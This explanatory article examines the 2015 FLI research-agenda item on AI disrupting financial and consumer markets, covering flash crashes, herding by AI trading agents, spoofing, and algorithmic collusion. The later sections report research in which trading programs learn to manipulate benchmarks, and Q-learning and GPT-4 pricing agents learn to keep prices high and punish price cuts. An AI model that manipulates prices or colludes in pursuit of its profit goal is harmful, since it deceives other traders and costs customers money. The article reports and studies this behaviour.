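# How AI could disrupt financial markets and industries: the "other market disruptions" question of 2015

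## What the 2015 agenda said about markets

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, circulated a list of research priorities for artificial intelligence (AI). A short item headed "Other market disruptions" concerns the economic disruption that AI could cause apart from its effect on jobs. Finance is the best-known case, because computer programs already did much of the trading in shares by then. But insurers, retailers and many other businesses also make money by predicting what people will do, and AI that predicts better could change which of them profit and which survive. Later research has examined sudden crashes, programs that learn to manipulate prices or collude, and the AI industry's own tendency to concentrate in a few firms.

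### The item and its versions

Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark drafted the list. Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Dewey was then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was FLI's president. They took input from people who attended a 2015 conference on the future of AI, and the list was the basis for an open letter supporting the same priorities. An early version, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, is dated 23 January 2015 (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). *AI Magazine* published a revised version under the same title that winter, when the letter had nearly 7,000 signatures (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). They posted the revised version on the preprint server arXiv in February 2016, when the letter had more than 8,000 (Russell,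 Dewey and Tegmark, 2016).

The two-sentence item comes second in a group of four on the economy. Its title includes the word "other" because it follows an item on forecasting the labour market. In the January version, the drafters wrote that "significant parts of the economy", such as finance, insurance, actuarial work (calculating risks for insurers and pension funds) and "many consumer markets", "could be susceptible to disruption through the use of AI ..." that "learn, model, and predict agent actions". They suggested finding such markets by looking for "a combination of high complexity and high rewards for navigating that complexity". They did not specify what the disruption would consist of, who would suffer from it or what a researcher should measure.

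By the winter, the phrase "agent actions" had become "human and market behaviors". In AI research, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, so the earlier phrase covered both a trading program predicting another program's next order and a shop predicting what its customers will do. The later phrase covers fewer kinds of actor but adds the behaviour of a whole market. Price movements result from the combined actions of many participants, and they may be predictable even when no single participant is.

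The drafters cited *Disruptive Technologies*, a 2013 report from the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, for the criterion. Its lead author, James Manyika, also gave them feedback on the list. *Disruptive Technologies* estimates the economic value that each of twelve technologies, including the automation of knowledge work, might affect by 2025. Because the report analyzes technologies rather than markets, and the 2015 drafters did not say which passage they had in mind, the citation provides some background for the criterion but little evidence to support it.

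The item mentions neither high-frequency trading, in which programs react within milliseconds or less, nor flash crashes, in which prices plunge and mostly recover within minutes, although both were familiar subjects by 2015. US share prices had a flash crash on 6 May 2010. In his introduction to *The future of computer trading in financial markets*, an earlier study for the UK government, John Beddington put high-frequency trading at over a third of share trading volume in the UK and close to three-quarters in the US. The 2015 list mentions "autonomous trading systems" only in the section on robust software, next to self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, as machines for which people would want strong guarantees. The research questions there mostly concern whether a single system does what its owner intends, but a market can also fail when every program in it works as intended.

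FLI also published a longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, partly to give ideas to people who might apply for its grants. The survey repeats the item almost word for word and then adds, "Are there other features?" It asks what makes an industry easier or harder to automate, and whether people could see the change coming 20 years ahead, ten years, six months or not at all. It also asks what drives "winner-take-all" industries, where a few sellers end up with most of the income. The survey suggests that software tends this way because a copy costs very little and the market is increasingly global, though cheaper entry might let start-ups challenge established products. It also asks whether the standard economic approach to antitrust law, the law against monopolies and cartels, would still fit an economy that ran largely on software and AI.

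### Which markets the criterion picks out

By itself, the criterion is far too broad. If a high reward for handling complexity is enough, most professions qualify, including surgery, tax law and structural engineering.

The criterion works better when combined with the item's first sentence, which is about predicting what others will do. Together they exclude structural engineers, since a steel beam is not an agent, but include insurers, who predict claims, and traders, who predict other traders. The criterion is also clearer if "rewards" means the gain from being slightly better than one's rivals, and if we ask how far that gain scales. An insurer with a million policies that improves its forecasts enough to save one dollar on each saves a million dollars, whereas a slightly better surgeon still operates on one patient at a time. This reading gives a good reason to single out finance and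 insurance, but it goes beyond the item's text, and a trial lawyer who predicts juries for very large fees remains a borderline case.

The criterion also misses some exposed markets. Imagine a small industry of firms that write product descriptions for online shops at five dollars apiece. The work is neither complex nor lucrative, so the industry doesn't meet the criterion, but a model that wrote an acceptable description for a cent would still put most of those firms out of business. They are exposed because entering their market is cheap. FLI's 2015 agenda raises cheap entry under winner-take-all industries but doesn't connect it to the question of which markets are exposed. Barriers to entry may also keep AI out of a complex and lucrative market for years, because the law requires a licence, a large capital reserve or a human signature.

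The rewards also last only as long as the skill is rare. Once several firms own machines that can handle the complexity, competition between them should bring the rewards down, so the market stops meeting the criterion at about the time the disruption has happened. The criterion is best treated as a rough guide to where firms have a strong motive to bring in AI. It doesn't show whether they can do so or who loses if they do.

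### Three meanings of "disruption"

"Disruption" can mean at least three things, and who loses depends on which one is meant. A market can malfunction, so that prices jump for no reason or trading stops. It can run smoothly but give customers worse prices, as when sellers' pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level. Or an industry's firms can lose their business to newcomers, which is what business writers usually mean by the term.

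An AI can harm competing firms without harming customers, and it can harm customers without any malfunction in the market. Suppose an AI broker charges half the usual commission and drives three older brokers out of business. Customers pay less, and trading goes on as before. If the AI broker then triples its commission, to one and a half times the old rate, customers are worse off than they were at the start, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

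The evidence also differs in each case. A malfunction shows up in price records, often within minutes. Worse prices are harder to establish because an investigator has to estimate what prices would have been in a competitive market. Displacement is easy to count but hard to judge, since it may benefit everyone except the displaced firms. Worse prices have become a current concern in finance. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reported simulations in which learning programs found ways to collude and even to manipulate prices for profit. A market in that state could keep running, at a cost to everyone else who trades in it.

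### Order books and trading programs

An exchange typically keeps an order book for each asset, a list of standing offers to buy or sell it at stated prices. Here is a small order book for an imaginary share.

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $20.04 | 500 |
| Sell | $20.03 | 300 |
| Sell | $20.02 | 100 |
| Buy | $20.00 | 200 |
| Buy | $19.99 | 300 |
| Buy | $19.97 | 400 |

The best bid, the highest price any buyer will pay, is $20.00. The best offer, the lowest price any seller will take, is $20.02. Nothing trades until somebody accepts one of these prices. A trader who wants 600 shares at once gets 100 of them at $20.02, 300 at $20.03 and 200 at $20.04, and pays a total of $12,019, or a little over $20.03 a share. The purchase also raises the best offer to $20.04.

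Liquidity is how much of an asset people can trade at once without moving its price much. With ten times as many shares at every price, the same order would be filled entirely at $20.02. If instead the two highest bids disappeared, someone who had to sell 100 shares would get $19.97 a share, three cents less than before.

Many of the standing offers come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices. A market maker that buys at $20.00 and sells at $20.02 makes two cents a share. It risks leaving a stale offer in the market. If good news suddenly makes the share worth $20.50, a faster trader will buy at $20.02 before the market maker can cancel. To reduce this risk, a market maker can get faster, widen the gap between its prices, or cancel its orders and wait.

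Speed is therefore valuable. In algorithmic trading, a computer program chooses and executes trades, whether or not it learns. High-frequency trading is a form of algorithmic trading that depends on reacting within milliseconds or less and holds positions only briefly. The University of Michigan computer scientist Michael Wellman (2016) gave an example in the talk *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*. A trader in New York City splits an order between several exchanges, and the first part arrives at the BATS exchange in Weehawken, New Jersey. High-frequency traders see it there and race to the New York Stock Exchange's computers in Mahwah and Nasdaq's in Carteret, on a scale of about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second). A winner can buy up the cheapest shares and offer them to the slower trader at a higher price.

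Wellman traced this race to continuous trading, in which even the smallest lead matters. In 2009 he had written about an alternative, the one-second call market, in which the exchange collects orders for a second, keeps them hidden and then matches them all at once. A lead of 200 microseconds would then seldom be worth paying for.

*Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare* (Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth, 2023) describes experimental markets in which programs replaced some human traders and could react faster to public news. Programs that posted standing offers, like those in the table, raised the total gains from trade, the usual measure of how well a market works, above the level of human-only markets. The surplus went to the programs, and the human traders did not benefit.

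### The grant to Michael Wellman

In the first round of the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, 37 researchers shared $6.5 million. Wellman received $200,000, slightly more than the average, for *Understanding and Mitigating AI Threats to the Financial System*. The project dealt with finance, one of the four areas in the 2015 item.

Wellman started from the 2008 financial crisis. He argued that a financial crisis, unlike a flood or an earthquake, is fundamentally a change in people's beliefs. They lose confidence in what assets are worth or in whether others can pay their debts, and real losses follow. Programs already dominated trading in large classes of assets, acting faster than humans could react, and nobody understood well how this affected stability. He proposed to search for weaknesses that AI traders could exploit and the conditions that make this possible.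 He also planned to model how a pricing error in one asset might spread into a wider panic through the network of debts between financial firms. The results were meant to inform market rules, monitoring tools and regulation.

In his 2016 talk, Wellman gave three reasons for treating programs differently from human traders. They are fast and precise enough to coordinate complex strategies across many markets. They act autonomously, applying their programming or what they have learned in circumstances that people may not have foreseen. They also scale, because a firm can copy a method across securities and exchanges worldwide. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Michael Wellman*, a profile for FLI, added that they adapt to their surroundings and so may learn to make money in dangerous ways that their programmers did not intend. Of these traits, only adaptation is specific to AI. Speed and scale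 are enough to cause an expensive accident. In 2012, for example, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes.

To study what an adaptive program might do, Wellman built the project around arbitrage, the practice of profiting from a difference in price for the same asset. If a share costs $30 in one market and $32 in another, a program that buys in the first and sells in the second makes $2, before costs. Wellman outlined increasingly aggressive ways a program with this one goal might behave. The least aggressive program only watches for price gaps. A more aggressive one widens them by moving the market, for instance through spoofing (placing orders with the intent to cancel them), which his team reproduced in simulation. The next level is a program that creates new gaps, through new financial instruments or by deliberately splitting markets, and the most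 aggressive program maliciously subverts markets. He also proposed public programs that would search for gaps without trading on them, to give early warning of what private ones might be finding.

Simulation alone would not have settled much, because the results depend heavily on how the researchers write the traders. If the traders are naive enough, almost any trick works on them. Wellman's remedy was empirical game-theoretic analysis:

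1. The researchers write a set of plausible trading strategies.
2. They simulate the market many times with different mixtures of these strategies and record what each one earns.
3. From the earnings they work out which mixtures are stable, meaning that no trader would gain by switching to another strategy in the set.
4. They change the market, find the stable mixtures again and compare the outcomes.

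In one comparison, Wellman measured how the other traders fared in a market with two market makers and in a market with one. The procedure lets simulated traders adjust to the change, as real traders would.

However, the stability holds only within the set of strategies that the researchers thought of, and trading firms keep theirs secret. Wellman told Kumar that he did not know how far programs were already manipulating markets, only that they could, and he described government regulators as "really outgunned" in technology. He thought that academics could still "reverse engineer what must be going on" without trading for money themselves. That is a reasonable hope for working out what a given market design would allow, but only trading records can show how often manipulation happens on real exchanges.

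## Sudden crashes and trading programs that act alike

Unlike an ordinary crash, a flash crash is not justified by any news, so prices soon recover. When a drug company announces that its main product has failed a trial, its shares may lose half their value in a second, but they stay down because the company is now worth less.

A flash crash also differs from a software error at a single firm, because there may be no faulty program to switch off. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital installed new software but left old code on one of its eight servers, which sent out a flood of unintended orders. Many share prices swung, but most of the damage fell on Knight, which lost $440 million, and the remedy was to switch off one faulty program.

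### The crash of 6 May 2010

US markets were nervous on 6 May 2010 because of bad economic news from Europe. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, noted that liquidity was drying up by mid-afternoon and that sellers were having trouble finding buyers. Bart Chilton was a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), a joint work with the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the official account of what followed:

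1. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell 9% of whatever volume had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.
2. High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. Because they hold positions only briefly, they soon started selling as well, in competition with the program.
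3. Arbitrageurs bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
4. High-frequency traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200.
5. Other buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28 the order book held bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.
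6. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to recover.

The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. The Dow Jones average of 30 large companies fell nearly 1,000 points in less than half an hour, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010). Individual shares took longer to stabilize than the E-mini, and the only bids available for some sell orders were placeholders of a cent. Most prices were back near their earlier levels by about 3 p.m.

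The selling program treated high trading volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then pushed the volume to 30,000 by passing the same contracts around, the program would sell 2,700, although no new buyer had arrived. Each kind of program therefore led the other to trade more, and the regulators' staff concluded that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity.

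The large order set off the crash in a market that was already short of buyers. High-frequency traders made the fall worse by selling as prices dropped, but they did not start it. Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit". In 2015 US prosecutors named another contributor when they charged a trader in London with spoofing in the E-mini that day, and he pleaded guilty the following year. None of this required AI that learns, since the selling program followed one simple, fixed rule.

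### The dispute over very fast price jumps

Smaller events of this kind may be common. Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, counted 18,520 price crashes and spikes in US shares between 2006 and 2011 that each lasted less than 1.5 seconds. Because no human can react usefully in that time, the researchers interpreted the jumps as a sign of trading programs interacting only with one another.

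Golub, Keane and Poon had already offered a simpler explanation for such events in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). They blamed the intermarket sweep order, which tells an exchange to fill it immediately from the exchange's own order book, without checking whether another exchange has a better price. One large sweep order can use up several price levels in a few milliseconds, and the price then looks as if it has crashed. A single trader can cause this with one order, without any interaction between trading programs.

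Both explanations predict fast jumps, so a jump's speed can't show which one is right. The count of 18,520 is therefore good evidence that order books can be thin for an instant, but much weaker evidence that programs trigger each other. If the order type causes the jumps, regulators could fix much of the problem by changing one rule.

### The argument about AI trading agents

In 2026 several central bankers warned of a related danger from AI trading agents, which choose trades by learning or reasoning and can place them on their own. *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) describes a June speech by Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability. She argued that if many firms deploy agents trained in similar ways on similar data, the agents could all react to a shock in the same way before any human has time to intervene.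 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised a similar concern in November about traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

The argument has three explicit premises: many firms use similar models, similar models react alike, and their reactions are too fast for people to oversee. It also needs a fourth, which its proponents seldom state: the shared reaction must be to sell, and to sell more than the remaining buyers can absorb. If every agent responds to bad news by moving money from one share into another, they all act alike, but the market as a whole need not fall.

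The premise about oversight is the easiest to accept, because in 2010 the worst of the fall in the E-mini took a few minutes, and nearly all bids disappeared within seconds. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quoted Breeden as saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and she doubted that firms could rely on a human in the loop for every action.

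Monoculture, in which many firms rely on the same or similar models, is plausible but harder to measure in trading. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that outside suppliers accounted for 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms rated as highly material in a 2026 survey, up from 35% two years earlier. But those systems have many uses, from fraud checks to writing code. Two funds that use the same model with different data, instructions and risk limits might also trade quite differently, so a common supplier is not enough to show that firms will trade alike. Researchers can test whether similar models react alike.

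### Experiments on identical agents

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), an article for the European Central Bank's research bulletin, reports an experiment that put AI agents in charge of investments in a simulated mutual fund. Each agent chose whether to redeem its shares (take its money out) or stay invested. The fund fails whatever the investors do if the economy is weak enough, while a strong enough economy lets it survive even when everyone leaves. In between, each investor does best by staying if the others stay and leaving if they leave.

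Some of the agents used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward of each action. These agents all redeemed, even when the economy was so strong that nobody had reason to. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. Suppose redeeming always pays $1, while staying pays $2 nine times out of ten and nothing when there is a default. Staying pays $1.80 on average. But an agent that meets a default early will rate staying below $1 and switch to redeeming, and from then on it gets little evidence to correct its estimate.

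The other agents were large language models, which reasoned from a written description of the situation. They never redeemed when the economy was strong. In the middle range of economic conditions, some predicted that the others would stay and some predicted that they would leave, even though the agents were identical and had the same instructions. This is evidence against assuming that investors who use the same model will act the same way, although unpredictable investors might worry a regulator almost as much as uniform ones.

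The researchers then gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy. This gave the agents something to base their expectations on, and they converged on the same action even though their information differed. Giving every firm's agent its own private data therefore does not reliably prevent herding.

In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) also found language models less prone to herding than the usual warning suggests. They reran classic laboratory experiments on herding with language models in place of human traders. The models relied mostly on their own private information and followed the crowd less than people had. But when explicitly instructed to maximise profit, they could be led to herd in situations where following others was profitable.

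These are small, artificial settings. The redemption game offers two choices and has no market price that could fall far enough to attract buyers back. Its language models also did not learn from their gains and losses, though a trading firm might well train one to do so. Still, the Q-learning agents withdrew from a healthy fund because each had learned the same bad lesson, which shows that how an agent learns can matter more than whether it shares a model with others.

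### Shared models and shared selling rules

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of similarity that warnings about monoculture usually treat as one. The first is that agents built on the same model make similar judgments about which shares to buy. The second is that agents follow similar automatic rules for cutting risk, such as "sell when prices become more volatile" or "halve the holding after a 15% loss".

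The study simulates wealth-management agents that trade 20 large US shares for their clients, with price movements drawn from real returns between 1990 and 2022. It first estimates how many independent investors the agents' opinions amount to when there are a great many clients:

N = 1 / [(1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H)]

Here h is the share of the variation in opinions that comes from each client's own circumstances, which Kohli set at 0.4, and c is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all models, set at 0.48. H is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares, a measure of concentration. For consumer chatbots in September 2026, when one supplier had 80.5% of usage, H was 0.66. The formula then gives an N of about 2.0, which means that millions of clients have only as much variety of opinion as two people. Even if the market were split among a very large number of tiny suppliers,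 N would rise only to about 3.5, because different models still agree a good deal.

In the simulation, shared opinions had almost no effect on falls in the whole market. An agent that buys one share usually sells another to pay for it, so shared opinions cause crowding in particular shares but little net selling. The selling rules, by contrast, tell every agent to get out of shares at once. Kohli measured the damage as the fall in the market index that the agents caused in the worst 1% of five-day periods. That fall was about 1.4% when agents managed 5% of the market and about 2.2% when they managed 15%. The table shows how several changes to the 5% case affect this measure.

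| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model suppliers in place of one dominant supplier | About 0% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Capping the agents' combined trading once it becomes heavy | −35% |
| Varying the settings of the selling rules | −52% |
| The cap, the slower trading and the varied settings together | −63% |

Concentration does matter when a supplier fails. An error that made the dominant supplier's model too pessimistic pushed the market down by about 1.05% at its worst, compared with 0.19% when the same error occurred at one of ten equal suppliers.

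Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points. They did not deepen the 2008 crash, because they sold early in that long decline and bought back before the bottom. These results suggest that such agents are dangerous mainly when markets fall quickly.

The result depends on assumptions that nobody can yet check. Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and the simulation has no bargain hunters to buy what the agents are dumping. More importantly, the study assumes that half the agents sell in response to volatility and that they all measure it with the same risk model. If firms asked the same language model to design their agents' rules, it might well give them all similar rules, and the two causes that Kohli separated would no longer be separate.

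Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* that the same technology could calm markets or worsen a crisis, depending on the size of the shock. After a small shock, AI that recognises a bargain will buy quickly, which limits the fall in prices and keeps the market calmer than human traders would. After a shock big enough to threaten a firm's survival, the best move is to sell before everyone else does. Every well-designed system will quickly reach that conclusion, so a crisis that once took days could unfold in minutes or hours. If they are right, a long quiet period after firms adopt AI agents would be little evidence of how those agents would behave in a crisis, and might lead regulators to relax at the wrong time.

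### How much agents trade today

So far, few firms seem to let AI agents trade freely. The best figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator. They published it on 26 October. DIGIT reported that 196 firms took part and that 105 of them answered the detailed questions about agents. A firm could report more than one type:

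| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement in real time | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or making payments, or planned to in the coming year. The sample is small and the firms described their own practices, but what is known about the big trading houses is consistent with these results. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own.

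Anand and colleagues cited a much larger estimate, that algorithmic trading based on machine learning makes up 60–70% of share trading in the US and other major markets. The two figures are compatible because this one counts trades, while the smaller one counts firms that give an agent broad freedom. A program can use machine learning to forecast the next price without being free to decide what it trades or how much it may lose.

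The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, judged in November 2026 that agents were still little used in critical functions. It wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). To learn more before agents spread, the Bank in June joined the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, and Germany's Bundesbank in a simulation, Project Logos. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a plan to have language models act as portfolio managers, compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for the conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. That comparison could fill the main gap in Kohli's study. The Bank might also make turmoil caused by AI the subject of its next exercise for the whole financial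 system, but it had not decided by late October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

### Halts, kill switches and batches

Trading halts have the best record of the proposed remedies. The five-second pause in 2010 gave buyers time to return. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* noted that in June of that year the SEC and the brokerage industry's own regulator began a trial of circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically after a large price move. A halt suits a flash crash because the price is wrong and somebody will notice if given a moment. It does much less when agents have a lasting reason to sell, since they can resume selling when the market reopens. Traders who expect a halt also have a reason to sell before it starts, and an AI agent could learn to predict halts very well.

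A kill switch cuts off a program, a firm or even a whole market. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called for one for AI in September 2026. A kill switch would have been ideal for Knight Capital, whose program was plainly broken. When many agents are acting alike but each is working properly, it is much less clear which to switch off. Some of them may be market makers, and removing those takes away the bids that everyone else needs. Switching off an agent also leaves its positions in place, so a person has to take over its portfolio in the middle of a crash. A firm would need to plan for that.

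Trading in short batches, such as Wellman's one-second call market, ends the race for microseconds and gives buyers up to a second to respond before a big sell order uses up the existing bids. That should prevent many of the very fast jumps, whichever side is right about their cause. But the 2010 program sold its 35,000 contracts over 13 minutes, an average of only about 45 per one-second batch. Batches might have calmed the fast traders around the program, but they would not have stopped it. They would also do little about wealth-management agents that all sell over the same few days.

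The most promising remedy for that kind of herding is to vary the agents' selling rules. Each client would still have a limit on losses, but the limits would not all trigger sales at the same time. Firms have little reason to do this on their own, because a rule that seems sensible for one client seems just as sensible for the next, and no firm can see how many rivals have chosen the same rule. A regulator would have to collect that information. Kohli proposed that firms report only encrypted totals of their agents' trades, which would let a regulator see when the agents were selling together without seeing any client's account.

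## Price manipulation and collusion learned by AI

When trading agents all sell in a crash, their owners usually lose money, but a program that learns to manipulate prices or collude makes money for its owner, who then has little reason to find out how. Manipulation and collusion cover several practices, which differ in what an investigator would have to prove.

| Practice | What happens | What it requires |
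|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | A trader distorts a price to mislead others | Deception and intent |
| Spoofing | A trader places orders in order to cancel them before they trade | Intent to cancel |
| Explicit collusion | Rivals agree on prices or trades | An agreement |
| Algorithmic collusion | Programs settle on prices or trades that bring more than competitive profits | Only a pattern of behaviour |

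A fund that buys a million shares because it wants to own them may raise the price a lot without manipulating it. Algorithmic collusion requires neither deception nor an agreement, but it must be profitable. The Q-learning investors that Anand and colleagues studied coordinated but did not collude, because they all withdrew from a healthy fund and were worse off as a result.

### Spoofing traders that learn from the order book

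Wellman illustrated spoofing with an FCA example of trades by Michael Coscia, whom a US jury convicted of spoofing in 2015. Coscia's program placed an order to buy 17 lots of an oil futures contract at 115.86, when the best offer was 115.88. Over the next quarter of a second it added three offers to sell, for 261 lots in all. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling, and the program bought its 17 lots. It cancelled the three large offers about 30 milliseconds later. Then it did the same in reverse, placing bids for 309 lots that Coscia never meant to buy, and sold its 17 lots at 115.88. The whole cycle took 0.6 seconds.

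Spoofing works on anyone who treats the order book as evidence of supply and demand, including programs that learn from it. Wellman's group simulated a market in which some traders ignored the order book, while others used recent orders to estimate how likely an offer at each price was to be accepted and then chose the price with the highest expected profit. A spoofer could exploit the traders that learned from the order book and move the market price.

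Wang and Wellman published the results in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017). The learning traders made prices more accurate and raised the total gains from trade when there was no spoofer. Adding a spoofer distorted prices and reduced the gains. Traders could have protected themselves by ignoring the order book, but it was still useful enough that some kept learning from it, so the market stayed vulnerable.

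The researchers wrote that spoofing strategy themselves, so the simulation shows that learning programs can be manipulated, but not that they would discover manipulation on their own. Widening price gaps, which spoofing can do, is the second of Wellman's four levels of behaviour for an arbitrage program. Kumar cited hacking accounts to report false events as an example of more malicious behaviour. The goal at every level is profit, so a program with no other goal has nothing to limit it to the lawful levels.

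Megan Shearer, then a doctoral student in Wellman's group, led research showing that a trading program could learn manipulation without being instructed to, according to the University of Michigan's *Senate testimony*. Her simulated program held a contract whose value depended on a benchmark, a reference price calculated from market trades. It learned to accept worse trades in the market to move the benchmark in its favour.

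### How programs learn to keep prices high

The 2015 item also named consumer markets, where the research on algorithmic collusion began. Much of it uses Q-learning, in which the program keeps its running estimates in a table, with an entry, Q, for each action in each situation. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, give the rule for updating an entry, which in slightly simplified notation is:

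new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, x′)]

The situation is s, the action is x and the resulting profit is π. The next situation is s′, and max Q(s′, x′) is its highest entry in the table. The discount factor ρ makes future profits count for slightly less than present ones, and α sets the weight of new experience. The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and a value based on the latest experience. If the old estimate is 100, α is 0.1, ρ is 0.95, the profit is 12 and the highest next entry is 110, the value from the latest experience is 12 + 0.95 × 110 = 116.5, so the estimate rises to 101.65. The program usually takes the action with the highest entry but sometimes tries a random one, which it does less often as it learns.

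Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two such programs set prices for similar products. The "situation" was simply the prices that both had charged in the previous round. The researchers measured the outcome with a profit-gain index:

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

In this formula, π is the average profit the programs earned, πN is the competitive profit and πM is what the two firms would earn if a monopolist set both prices. If the firms would earn $100 a day under competition and $200 under monopoly, and the programs earn $180, the index is (180 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.8. The programs typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

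High prices alone might only mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both then returned to their old prices over several rounds. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, which made cutting unprofitable.

The main reason to doubt that the result matters in practice is that the programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. If firms set one price a day, 500,000 rounds would take nearly 1,400 years. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the simulation would have to include realistic rivals. More competitors also weaken the effect. In the same study, the index fell from 0.85 with two firms to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

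Whether pricing programs collude also depends on their learning method. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven standard methods, not including Q-learning, in a market where two firms sell identical goods and the cheaper one takes every customer. After ten million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings that excluded a method called UCB ended near the competitive price. Two UCB programs paired with each other kept prices near the maximum. Collusion therefore seems specific to certain learning methods in certain markets.

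### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) looked for the effect in a real market, German petrol retail, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station priced, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so they used adoption across each station's brand to help isolate the software's effect.

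Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it, and the increase was 28% in an early version of the study. The increase took about a year to appear. This is what one would expect if the programs were slowly learning not to undercut each other. If the software had only forecast demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without local competitors.

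This is the best field evidence for algorithmic collusion, but it is indirect. The researchers inferred who had adopted the pricing software and could not inspect it, so they couldn't test whether it punished price cuts as Calvano's programs did.

### Language models that set prices

Language models avoid the problem of training time because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents based on GPT-4 into a market closely modelled on Calvano's. Each run lasted only 300 rounds. In every round, each agent received up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was a program.

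The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. One repeated that profit was the goal, and the other stated that a lower price usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the one that stressed profit led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A manager could easily write either version without intending to fix prices.

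Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written reasoning affected what they charged. They returned to an early round of the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. The agent then set a substantially higher price. The agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several rounds, much as Calvano's programs had. The main results held when they repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-5.2.

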